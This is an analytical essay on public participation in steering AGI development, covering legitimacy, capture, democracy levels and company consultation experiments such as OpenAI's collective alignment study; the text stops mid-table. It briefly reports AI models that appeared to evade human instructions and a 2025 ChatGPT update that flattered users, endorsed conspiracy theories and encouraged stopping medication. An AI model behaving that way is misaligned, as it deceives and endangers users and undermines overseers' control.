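# Public participation in steering AGI development: legitimacy, quality control and capture

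## Who steers AGI development now, and what could the public contribute?

Public steering of AI is any arrangement in which many people outside the developers and governments help direct how companies build advanced AI. Its advocates have proposed surveys, citizens' assemblies, votes, pooled money or computing power, petitions and protest. Their usual concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. They usually address their proposals to the frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable AI models. In late 2026 these are chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

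People disagree about whether AGI already exists. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought AGI was here, and so did Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Neither gave a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), and researchers have never agreed on one. Among the researchers Musser interviewed for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first large language models, while Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would need far less data and computing power than today's. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, but AI still struggles with ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six leading models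 on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its own staff. Yet AI already writes most of the code at the major AI companies, according to *Policy on the AI Exponential* by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, so these companies are building the next models partly with the current ones.

### The decisions that shape a model

A model results from a series of smaller decisions rather than one big decision to build AGI. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) mapped the points in this series where outsiders could have a say. They cover machine learning in general, from filters for job applications to chatbots, and observe that a small number of people currently make most of the consequential decisions centrally.

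The first decision is whether to build the system at all. For a narrow tool, the people it affects could set conditions in advance. For example, a job-application filter may go ahead only if tests show that its bias is below an agreed threshold. This approach is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no single use to approve. Bachmann and colleagues would require a separate authorisation for each application. That would not settle whether to train the general model in the first place, which the developer and the investors who pay for the training decide today.

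The text, images and code in a model's training data determine much of what it will do well or badly, and a few people at the developer usually choose the sources and the filtering rules. The public supplies much of the raw material, often without thinking of it as a contribution, by posting reviews, solving the picture puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, or carrying a phone that reports its location. These contributors typically get no pay or influence in return.

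Some of the data also needs labels, such as whether a comment counts as abusive. Annotators supply them, often through online piecework platforms. When annotators disagree, a majority vote commonly settles the label, sometimes with extra weight for the more reliable annotators. AI development therefore already includes a very limited kind of voting, in which annotators vote on the answers to questions the developer has written, using only the labels the developer permits.

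Engineers choose the model's architecture and its training objective, the quantity that training pushes up or down. Most outsiders couldn't vote sensibly on the details, but they may well care about the consequences, such as how much energy a design uses or how an objective trades accuracy against safety and cost. Bachmann and colleagues warn that developers at this stage can easily cite technical constraints as a reason to disregard public opinion altogether.

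After this first stage, called pretraining, a model can continue text but does not yet behave as a helpful assistant. Developers teach it to do so largely through preference training, in which human or AI judges compare possible answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce the answers the judges rate higher. The human judges are paid annotators, and developers tend to average out their disagreements as if they were measurement error. On questions of values, those disagreements may be the most important information the annotators provide.

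Frontier developers also write a document describing how their model should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. In a technique called constitutional AI, an AI judge rates answers against such a document, so a change of wording can alter how the model responds to everyone who uses it. Bachmann and colleagues suspect that in practice a company board often decides the contents. The document is still well suited to public input because it is written in ordinary language, and people need no training in machine learning to have a view on what a chatbot should refuse to do.

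Last, the developer tests the finished model and decides whether to release it. Even when everyone has accepted the thresholds beforehand, people can still disagree about whether the model has met them, and someone has to decide how much risk is tolerable. In October 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an interviewer that what AI brings and the agency it leaves to people justified "some bad things happening". Austin (2026) objected in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody had elected Altman to make that choice.

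### Who sets the pace

This map omits the most disputed decision of late 2026, which was how fast to develop AGI. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower gains in capability so that work on the risks could keep up. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches human intentions and values). No incident had prompted the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A few weeks earlier, the nonprofit METR, which Anthropic had invited to examine internal data and interview staff, had estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before.

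Anthropic's leadership set the standard that the company had to meet, chose the length of the delay, and will judge in January whether to extend it. The rest of the world learned of the decision from Amodei's (2026) essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which also explained why the company would not simply stop: authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and safe development is possible. By this reasoning, a six-week delay is a real sacrifice, because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei also did not want to leave these decisions to companies permanently. The essay outlines legislation with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside each company, and limits on how quickly AI may be used to improve AI.

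On the same day, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which presents human control as "the reason to place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes". Superintelligence here means AI well beyond human ability. The limits would be "evolving", and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, read this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, but evolving limits do depend entirely on who is allowed to change them.

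Karpf (2026) had objected to the whole approach in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Karpf grants that Amodei is sincere, but argues that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, that its proposals all suited Anthropic, and that it could revise them whenever they got in its way. Anthropic's later decision to hold back its own next model weakens this objection a little, but the main point stands because a company can lift restrictions it imposes on itself.

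Governments also influence the pace of development. According to Austin, President Trump first threatened the frontier developers with prosecution and regulation if they tried to slow down, then invited their leaders to Washington in late September, where they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to regulate themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are meanwhile setting up their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. They are modelling it on the self-regulator of American stockbrokers, which works under a federal agency that can overrule it, but the new body has no such supervisor. Austin objects that none of this went through a legislature, an open process or a public vote. The accord has some democratic basis because an elected president presided over it, but only for Americans, and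 only to the extent that any presidential action does.

Real power over the direction of AI still lies with the developers, the firms that sell them chips and cloud computing, their investors, and policymakers. The Collective Intelligence Project listed these groups in *We should all get to decide what to do about AI*, before its first experiments with public input.

### Judgement, resources and attention

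People who are not on that list can contribute judgement, resources or attention, each of which works and fails differently.

Members of the public contribute judgement when they say what ought to happen, whether in a survey, an assembly or a vote. The Collective Intelligence Project planned "alignment assemblies", in which ordinary people would discuss online what they needed, hoped for and feared from AI. It partnered with OpenAI and Anthropic and scheduled two pilots, one to gather the public's questions about AI's risks and ways of testing for them, and the other to ask how a model should behave when values conflict. The convener of such a process organises it, sets the questions and receives the results, and can shape the outcome considerably before discussion begins. The convener can select participants by lottery, known as sortition, usually with quotas so that the group resembles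 the population. It can also let people volunteer, known as self-selection, which over-represents those who care most. A citizens' assembly uses sortition, and its members hear evidence and deliberate before making recommendations. One proposal would put the pace of AGI development to a global assembly. Opinion polls also ask for judgement, but respondents give each answer much less thought.

People who contribute money, computing power or other resources that developers need gain influence only if the terms grant it. Anthropic's stock market flotation in November 2026 raised $81 billion, the largest sum on record, but the buyers got very little say in the company. Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company's seven founders jointly hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes, however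 many shares the public owns. A separate trust with five seats elects most of the board. Ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote, according to the company's filing. The one exception is that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their special share, its votes follow the split among the public's votes. Amazon and Google hold stock that has no vote except where the law requires one.

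Attention means making the people in power notice and worry, through petitions, protest, or votes cast with AI in mind. Campaigners have asked the industry to slow down for years, including in open letters, and ABC News reports that the pressure mounted in the months before Anthropic's delay, after AI models had appeared to evade human instructions. It is hard to say how much the campaigning achieved. In the September essay, Amodei gave the speed of recent progress as the first reason for changing his mind, though a chief executive has little reason to credit protesters. Attention also carries less information than judgement. A company can learn from a march that people are alarmed, but it can hardly learn which clause of its behaviour document they would rewrite.

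### Access, consultation and control

Bachmann and colleagues note that talk of "democratising" AI often lumps together aims that may conflict. A free chatbot lets more people use AI. Releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) for anyone to download lets more people adapt the model and build on it. Both widen access without giving the public a say in what the developer trains next. Wider access can even work against public governance, because an assembly that votes to withdraw a model cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already copied.

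Within governance, being consulted differs from having control. Bachmann and colleagues offer a small piece of mathematics that makes the difference easy to see. They treat an AI system as a function *f*, which takes a user's request *X* and the stated preferences *P* of *n* affected parties, and returns an output *Y*:

*f*(*X*, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ) = *Y*

If *Y* stays the same whatever anyone puts into the *P*s, the system ignores all parties equally. Many current systems do this. If the *P*s do make a difference, people have at least been heard. But the developer still chooses *f* and can replace it with another function next month, which is why Bachmann and colleagues don't count the developer among the *n* parties. The public has control only to the extent that it helps choose *f* or can stop the developer from changing it.

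The worked example also illustrates another danger. A chatbot advises school pupils on where to study, and ten parties submit preferences: the education authorities, the parents' associations, and eight universities and colleges that each want their own agenda to feature prominently. Counting the submissions equally would give 80% of the weight to institutions promoting themselves and none to the pupils, who submitted nothing.

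Capture occurs when a group whose aims differ from the public's gains control of a public process. It can happen through numbers, as it might here, or through money. Karpf expects the outside evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside AI companies to be captured through money, because evaluators who earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn will sooner or later apply for the engineers' jobs. A public process is open to similar pressure from its convener, the companies that fund it, and any small group that cares far more than everyone else and turns up in force.

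Any scheme for public steering of AGI development has to meet three requirements. It must be legitimate, so that people have reason to accept its decisions even when they disagree with them. Its judgements must be good enough to act on, in a field where specialists cannot agree on whether AGI has arrived. It must also resist capture, which gets harder as the process gains power, because people will try hard to control a process that can delay a frontier model.

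## What would make public steering legitimate?

Public steering needs the kind of legitimacy that lets people who opposed a decision see why it still applies to them, as a motorist who voted against a new speed limit can. Sociologists usually use "legitimacy" to mean that people do in fact accept a decision. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, takes the sociologists' view, on which power is legitimate if the people under it widely believe that its holders use it rightfully. Power can be legitimate in one sense and not the other, since people sometimes trust a swindler or distrust an honest court.

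Abiri treats social media as a warning for AI companies. The platforms let far more people publish and organise than before, but the public still came to ask why a handful of firms should set the rules for everyone's speech. A company could face the same question about its AGI, even if the AGI behaved perfectly.

### Why people might deserve a say

Much of the case for public steering rests on the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should be able to take part in it as an equal. If AGI will change nearly everyone's work and politics, nearly everyone has a claim to take part in decisions about it. Lazar and Pascal argue in *AGI and Democracy*, an early 2024 essay for Harvard's Ash Center, that AGI is not inevitable, so building it is a choice, and that a few people at very few companies are making that choice for everyone else.

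Taken literally, the principle is too broad. It would give a bakery's regulars a vote on whether the bakery closes, and nobody thinks they should have one. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) narrow the principle with three conditions: the costs or benefits fall on outsiders, the outsiders cannot reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the expense of a democratic process. The bakery fails the second condition because its regulars can buy bread elsewhere. A company's decision on how safe a model must be before release plausibly meets all three, and so does a drastic change to a model that many people depend on. Ovadya and colleagues would leave most ordinary choices about using AI to the individual.

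People also have a claim to a say when a developer puts them at risk. A surgeon needs the patient's consent before a dangerous operation, but a developer whose model might help a terrorist make a pathogen has not asked the people the pathogen would kill. Requiring each person's consent would be unworkable, though. If everyone could veto every risk, nobody could drive a car. Nobody could delay a model either, because patients whom it would have helped to cure might die in the meantime. For ordinary risks, societies replace individual consent with rules they make together, such as speed limits and driving licences. A developer that sets its own risk threshold has neither the consent of the people it puts at risk nor permission under rules made collectively.

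Experts know more about how likely a model is to fail, but this gives them no special authority on how much failure is worth accepting for how much benefit. Altman's remark about accepting some harm for the sake of AI's benefits was a value judgement. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which concerns AI in public spaces, proposes that residents control the objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, while experts work within those limits. I expect this division to be hard to maintain in practice, because whoever estimates a risk strongly influences whether it looks acceptable.

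In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) argue that developers should listen to the people affected even when it improves nothing else, because listening is the only way to treat them as equals and avoid dominating them. They think it is too weak to defend participation only on the grounds that it produces better AI, since that defence fails as soon as another method gets better results. The philosopher Sean Donahue has a related objection to rule by experts or by AI. According to Stone's summary of *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy*, Donahue argues that such rule would deny a people the chance to reach moral achievements together.

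Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) add in *The Right to AI* that the public produced the data the models depend on and should therefore manage it collectively. That seems a better argument for giving the public a share of the profits, or a say over data, than for giving it a vote on when to release a model.

### Which public?

A vote can't settle who is entitled to vote, because somebody has to choose the voters for that vote as well. Democratic theorists call this the boundary problem. For AGI, the obvious choices of electorate are a model's users, the citizens of the country where its developer is based, and everyone alive.

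Suppose an American developer has a new model that does office work cheaply, and 80% of the developer's existing users, 55% of American adults and 45% of adults worldwide want it released. Whether a majority supports the release depends on which of these groups the developer asks.

Users have experience of earlier models and get most of the direct benefit. But a clerk replaced by the model may never have used it, and neither may a pensioner defrauded with its help. American citizens can enforce their decision through courts and elections, which is a large practical advantage. They also benefit from the developer's taxes and whatever strategic edge the model brings, but they are only about 4% of the world's population, and some of the lost jobs may be in Manila.

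A vote of everyone alive would fit the all-affected principle best, but it would give people in India and China more than a third of the votes, and no existing institution could hold it or enforce the result. Ovadya and colleagues favour panels chosen by lottery partly because these can work at any scale, even where governments keep poor records of where people live. Even a global panel would leave out people not yet born.

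The all-subjected principle, a rival to the all-affected principle, holds that only people whom a decision coerces should have a say in it. A customer who can cancel a subscription then has no right to a say, but a benefits claimant does if the government uses the model to decide the case. The developer's employees have a stronger case than its customers because they have to follow its orders. The public entitled to a say is much smaller today under this principle than under the all-affected principle. It would grow if employers and governments made AGI impossible to avoid, which is roughly what the developers predict.

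The public affected by a general-purpose model also changes over time. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, point out that new uses keep appearing after release, and each one affects people nobody thought to consult. A panel that represents the right public may therefore no longer do so a few months later.

### One release vote, judged three ways

Political scientists commonly distinguish three sources of legitimacy. Fritz Scharpf separated input (who takes part) from output (how good the results are), and Vivien Schmidt added throughput (how fairly and openly the process runs). Suppose the American developer draws 1,000 adults by lottery from across the United States, gives them a weekend to study the evidence, and asks them whether it should release its model. The panel votes 560 to 440 in favour.

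The input is fairly good by American standards, because every adult had the same chance of selection. It gets worse if most of those invited decline, since the people who accept will tend to have spare time or strong opinions. Quotas for age and education only partly correct for this. The developer could have had a hundred thousand participants by opening the vote to anyone online, but self-selection would probably have made the input worse. Neither version has any input legitimacy for people in Manila.

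Throughput legitimacy depends on things the final count does not reveal. Whoever wrote the question may have left out the option of releasing the model to hospitals first. If the developer's own staff presented the safety tests, the 440 participants will suspect that they heard a sales pitch. Some of the evidence, such as exactly how the model helps with making weapons, is dangerous to share, so the panel has to rely on a summary from a person it trusts. Ovadya and colleagues would check whether participants were informed, had time to deliberate, and produced a decision specific enough to carry out. They would also check whether outsiders could follow the process and whether it could withstand manipulation.

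Some evidence suggests that people care about throughput for its own sake. Wielinga and Buijsman describe an experiment by Lee and colleagues on an algorithm that divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make participants think it fairer, but letting them discuss and change the division did, even though 80% of the groups kept the original division. Wielinga and Buijsman take this as evidence that people value being heard, but acknowledge that the participants may instead have found that no better division was available.

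Output legitimacy, which depends on results, comes last. If the released model is useful and harmless, many of the 440 will come round, and if it causes a disaster, the 56% vote will console nobody. If the panel had voted no, the benefits it gave up would have been easy to advertise, but nobody would have seen the harm it prevented. Judging by results therefore makes refusals look worse than they are. It can also make the vote seem unnecessary, because a company that decides wisely on its own also gets good results. Tech companies sometimes describe spreading AI's benefits widely as "democratizing" it, but a company can do that without giving the public a say. *Democratizing AI* (New Global Politics) objects that democracy centrally involves a fair and equal procedure for deciding matters of public concern.

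### Accepting a lost vote

The real test of legitimacy is whether the 440 who lost accept the outcome as fair. Political scientists call this willingness losers' consent. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) report an experiment on how to increase it in *AI and Collective Decisions*, with 181 American crowdworkers balanced between liberals, moderates and conservatives.

Fulay and colleagues asked the participants to vote on three proposals about work: using race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, and strongly favouring domestic applicants over foreign ones. Before the vote, an AI held a 45-minute spoken interview with about half of the participants about their lives and their experience of these issues. Separately, about half saw a map of the other participants, arranged by how strongly a language model predicted each would support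 the proposal. Those who saw the map had to open three profiles, one from each part of the range, and could hear people explain their experiences in their own voices. The four groups, which got the interview, the map, both or neither, each had between 42 and 48 people.

Then everyone lost. Whichever way a participant had voted, the screen reported that the decision had gone the other way.

Among people who had not done the interview, the map raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations (90% confidence interval 0.41 to 1.01) and understanding of how the decision came about by 0.77 (0.47 to 1.07). Willingness to abide by the decision rose by 0.34, though the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.06). The map did not detectably change what people thought of the policies, so they seem to have trusted the process more without being persuaded that the policies were better.

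The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but it reduced the map's effect on trust by 0.53. People who had both the interview and the map gained only about 0.18 in trust. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewed participants felt more invested and so reacted more strongly when the decision went against them. If that is right, a convener who asks people for their views and then decides against them may do worse than one who only shows them how others think.

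The participants were paid volunteers reacting to hypothetical workplace decisions, so it is uncertain how far the numbers carry over to a real vote on AGI. Fulay and colleagues also fixed every result in advance, then chose which real profiles to show so that the average support on the map matched it. In follow-up interviews, some participants said they had suspected the percentages were not real until hearing their own recording convinced them that the profiles were genuine. This deception is reasonable in a legitimate experiment, but it is troubling that a good display increased people's trust in a decision that no vote had produced, because a company could do the same thing for worse reasons.

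### How much power changes hands

Trust is a poor guide to whether people really have a say, so it helps to measure how much power an organisation has given up. Ovadya and colleagues do this with their Democracy Levels, modelled on the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars. Their running example is a set of rules on how far an AI may go in persuading people.

| Level | What the public process does | What the organisation hands over |
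|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Nothing; it writes the rules itself |
| L1 | Recommends | Nothing binding; it picks the question, and interprets the answer as it likes |
| L2 | Writes rules that are ready to use | The freedom to ignore them; they take effect unless it amends or vetoes them by a procedure or criteria it set beforehand |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The veto, except where the rules prove infeasible |
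| L4 | Makes binding decisions whenever a set condition occurs, such as the planned deployment of a new model | The choice of when to ask |
| L5 | Also decides when and how such processes take place, under a system of checks and balances | Control over the arrangement itself |

At L1, the panel's 560 votes for release are only advice. At L2, the developer would have to follow them unless it had grounds for a veto that it had listed beforehand, such as the discovery of a certain kind of security flaw. At L3, the developer could not overrule the panel, but it could decline to convene one for the next model. At L4, the vote would be automatic, so the developer could not skip it. Only at L5 could the public's own institutions decide to vote on training runs as well as releases.

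An organisation can be at different levels for different decisions. Ovadya and colleagues imagine a company at L2 for releasing models and L4 for its behaviour document. They put Anthropic's experiment with publicly written principles at roughly L1, and say it could have been L2 if the company had set criteria in advance for editing and rejecting proposals. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on individual posts, reaches L4 for those posts but only L1 for its advice on general policy. The Board was never meant to represent the public, so a high level means that power has moved, but not necessarily to the public.

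Ovadya and colleagues do not assume that a higher level is better. A badly informed panel does little damage at L1 but can do a lot at L3. They would raise the level only when the process is good enough, the public knows about it and accepts it, and outside watchdogs can hold the organisation to its promise. The organisation must also be able to bind itself, legally or technically. I suspect this last condition is the hardest for a frontier developer to meet. If a board promises to obey a panel but can repeal the promise at its next meeting, the company has arguably kept its veto and is still at L2.

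### Consultation without control

Lazar and Pascal welcome experiments with public input but insist that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control". A company that accepts public input has already decided which choices to open to it, and will often have a financial reason to keep the public away from the important ones, such as where the training data comes from. Lazar and Pascal expect investors who have put in tens of billions to set the agenda whatever the company's formal structure. They call for deep democratic oversight and a publicly funded developer alongside the private ones. They also want the public to decide first whether it wants AGI at all.

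Lazar and Pascal cite human cloning as evidence that societies can refuse a technology. It does show that restraint is possible, but cloning people was never likely to bring much money or military advantage, and AGI could bring both. It supports their case, though, that the public can later reverse a decision not to build AGI. They fear that once AGI governs better than people do, people will hand it one task after another until too little democracy remains to reverse the decision to build it.

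Others make the harsher charge that consultation earns companies approval they don't deserve. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein arranged citizen participation on a ladder of eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She placed informing and consulting people in the middle and counted both as tokenism. Mushkani and colleagues place most AI projects there at best, and note that critics call the result "participation-washing". The Odyssean Institute, which is developing its own method for citizen deliberation, compares OpenAI's programme of public input to "market research masquerading as a public good". For *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) interviewed some of the teams that OpenAI funded and found that the project rested on several shared, mostly unspoken assumptions. They would like to see other forms of participation, perhaps from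 outside the tech industry.

*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), a study of participation in the public sector, argues that institutions have become very good at documenting what communities tell them without letting it limit their power. They can then cite a thick file of public comments as proof of a fair process, whether or not anyone acted on the comments.

People usually defend consultation by saying that organisations have to start somewhere. Ovadya and colleagues argue that companies and the public both need practice, that taking on too much at once can backfire, and that published levels let outsiders catch a company claiming to be more democratic than it is. I find this persuasive for companies that label their exercises honestly. A company that says it asked 1,000 people for advice and may ignore them hasn't deceived anyone. But if a company says the public wrote its rules, people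 should ask which of its plans would have changed if the public had answered differently.

### The case for ordinary politics

In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich gives five reasons for opposing calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. The calls rest on weak foundations, because they do not answer a genuine demand for legitimacy. The proposals duplicate existing institutions. Participation uses up resources in ways that lead to injustice, and it is morally short-sighted, creating oversights and moral problems of its own. Finally, it is the wrong kind of response in both theory and practice. Himmelreich would instead improve the democratic quality of administrative and executive bodies.

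The charge of short-sightedness has some support from writers who favour public involvement. Cohen and Suzor observe that a majority may share an interest, such as freedom from harassment, but miss a specific threat to it that falls mainly on a small group. A well-run agency could have a duty to look for such threats, whereas a panel might never think of them.

On cost, *The urban right to AI* compares AI with physical infrastructure, on which cities already pay to consult the public, and proposes spending in proportion to the risk. By that standard, even an expensive assembly on AGI would be cheap compared with training a frontier model. But participation also takes time, and the leading developers are so close together that a company would lose much of its lead if it ran a two-month process before every release. Ovadya and colleagues reply that democratic processes need not be slow if someone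 invests in improving them, but this is still mostly a hope.

The objection that existing institutions make new ones redundant is strongest where those institutions have real authority. Most countries, for example, have laws and courts that can deal with a biased lending algorithm. The objection is much weaker for the pace of AGI development, where the United States relies on the voluntary White House accord. Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, grant that using existing democratic structures requires little new infrastructure. They add that such efforts can get stuck in existing political disputes, and apply only to decisions that stay within the borders of democratic societies. Ovadya and colleagues argue that democratic legitimacy should not depend on the slowest-moving actor, and note that governments can themselves be undemocratic. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025),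 in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, examine eight common arguments for scepticism about democratising AI and conclude that all of them, though plausible at first glance, are misconceived.

Himmelreich is more convincing about who should have the final say. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, support participation in AI but insist that exercises run by private companies cannot replace democratic politics, especially on matters of great public concern. Abiri reaches a similar conclusion about private rule-making. A company can improve how it uses its power by writing careful rules and setting up an impartial appeals board, but none of its own procedures can justify its having that power. Abiri looks for that justification in public law and in institutions that a political community already recognises as its own.

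### Objecting afterwards

People can also influence a decision they took no part in if they have a right to challenge it. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* raises the same worry about burdening citizens and proposes indirect democratic oversight. It also describes systems that would let people directly contest the AI decisions they are subject to as promising. Courts and ombudsmen already do this for government decisions. Contestation requires much less of the public than an assembly does, because only those with a grievance need to act. They can also raise matters that the convener left off the agenda.

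Cohen and Suzor set out three conditions for this to work with AI companies:

- People must be able to organise, since a single user has neither the money nor the expertise to take on a frontier developer.
- Someone other than the person who made the decision must have the power to review it.
- The challengers need information that does not come from the company, for example from independent audits.

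Zimmermann's *How to really democratize AI* also gives journalists an important part in this. Cohen and Suzor do not expect all dissent to go through official channels, and mention the activists who disabled driverless cars in San Francisco by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Abiri adds that a successful challenge should change the rule as well as give the complainant a remedy.

ChatGPT's users influenced OpenAI in April 2025 without any formal right to a say. After OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, people posted examples of it flattering them, endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging them to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, point out that the complaints worked because the fault was widespread and made for entertaining posts.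 A less entertaining fault that harmed only a few hundred people might have gone unnoticed.

One proposal is a permanent system in which anyone affected can report a problem, and an administrator looks for patterns and acts when the reports meet a criterion set in advance. The American system for reporting vaccine side effects works this way, and frequent reports of heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination are the kind of pattern that leads to further investigation. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body. Only an outside body would satisfy Cohen and Suzor's condition on independent review.

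All of this assumes that somebody can still correct the mistake. OpenAI could withdraw its update because the model ran on computers it controlled. If a released model helps someone start an epidemic, an appeal comes too late. A right to object afterwards therefore becomes a poorer substitute for a say beforehand as the possible harm grows.

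## What has happened when AI companies asked the public?

Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have all consulted the public about AI since 2022, and enough time has passed to check what they did with most of the answers. No company is known to have promised beforehand to follow the result.

### The first experiments

Meta ran the earliest large exercise in 2022, working with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team. Nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries met online in small groups to discuss harassment on Meta's virtual-reality platform. Meta held two more of these Community Forums in 2023 and 2024, on generative AI, each with over 1,000 people from several countries. Participants discussed how open chatbots should be with users, how chatbots should handle cultural sensitivities, and what data companies should keep. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In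 AI Governance*, Landemore, a political theorist and leading advocate of citizens' assemblies, takes the forums as proof that public deliberation can work at a large scale. However, Landemore describes the two AI forums as one-off pilots that measured sentiment, and wants Meta to replace them with a standing institution.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project went further in 2023 and trained a model on public input. In their experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, about 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals through Polis, an online tool that identifies statements that opposing camps support. The researchers turned the popular statements into a constitution, trained a model on it, and compared this model with one trained on the constitution Anthropic's staff had written. They estimated that the two constitutions shared about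 half their ideas.

The model trained on the public's constitution gave less biased answers in some areas than the model trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. Landemore concludes that public input can make a model better as well as more legitimate. The experiment does at least suggest that a thousand non-experts can write rules for a model without seriously harming its performance. It is weaker evidence that the public knew something Anthropic's staff didn't, because a constitution with the same emphasis on fairness might have reduced the measured bias no matter who wrote it.

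Very little of the public's constitution seems to have reached the product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said in the model card (the technical document that accompanies a model) that it had added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights.

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, also launched in 2023, funded 10 teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to build prototypes for gathering public views. The programme was meant to produce tools, so it gave OpenAI no public verdict to accept or reject. Landemore, who advised the programme, writes that it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could have supported. OpenAI later started asking people directly. By February 2025, when it published *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, it had run pilot studies with about 1,000 people and said it wanted to hear from a broader public.

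### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes the best-documented consultation so far. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Roughly a third lived in the United States, and the rest in countries including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. Participants had to be able to read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language.

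Each participant saw between 5 and 20 requests that a user might send to a chatbot, with four possible answers to each. They ranked the answers, explained their ranking, rated some ready-made criteria for a good answer, and could add their own. They did not read the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.

OpenAI had generated the requests to cover a dozen passages of the Spec on which reasonable people might differ. In one example from *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a user asks whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. In another, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued.

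To compare the participants' rankings with the Spec, OpenAI gave the Spec to its model GPT-5 Thinking and told it to rank the same answers accordingly, a set-up it called the Model Spec Ranker. Participants agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness, objectivity and admitting uncertainty. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

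The 80% figure depends heavily on the ranker. As OpenAI points out, a rule such as "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum" can support several different rankings, so another model might have ranked the answers differently. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 on data about human preferences, which probably influenced its rankings. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training and would have appeared whatever the Spec contained. One way to test this would be to have GPT-5 rank the answers without the Spec.

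Although the study had 1,000 participants, an average of only about 17 judged each request in the data that Hitzig and colleagues released. With so few people, even a 60–40 split could easily be chance, so the study is much more reliable on patterns across many requests than on any single request.

OpenAI then had to turn rankings of particular answers into edits to a general document. It tried two methods:

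- In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed new wording. The ranker then ranked the answers again under the new wording, and OpenAI selected the proposals that brought its rankings closer to the participants'.
- In the human-led method, a researcher read through the responses and proposed changes. A model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported each change, contradicted it or didn't address it.

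The researcher caught things that the automated method missed. For example, the researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a researcher can't read everything if the number of participants grows from a thousand to a million.

### What reached the Model Spec

OpenAI's internal reviewers weighed the proposals against safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks the study could not reveal. OpenAI distinguished clarifications, where participants wanted what the Spec already intended, from changes of principle. It warned that it was less likely to adopt changes to the Spec's higher-ranking rules.

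Two secondary accounts report what the reviewers decided. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces the old and new wording of one adopted change, along with two proposals that OpenAI did not adopt. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account. Readers can check the results against the version of the Spec that OpenAI (2025) published on October 27, two months after the study.

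| What participants wanted | OpenAI's decision | The Spec in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a general audience, whatever the topic | Adopted as a clarification | Allows it explicitly, including content about a particular politician, party or campaign |
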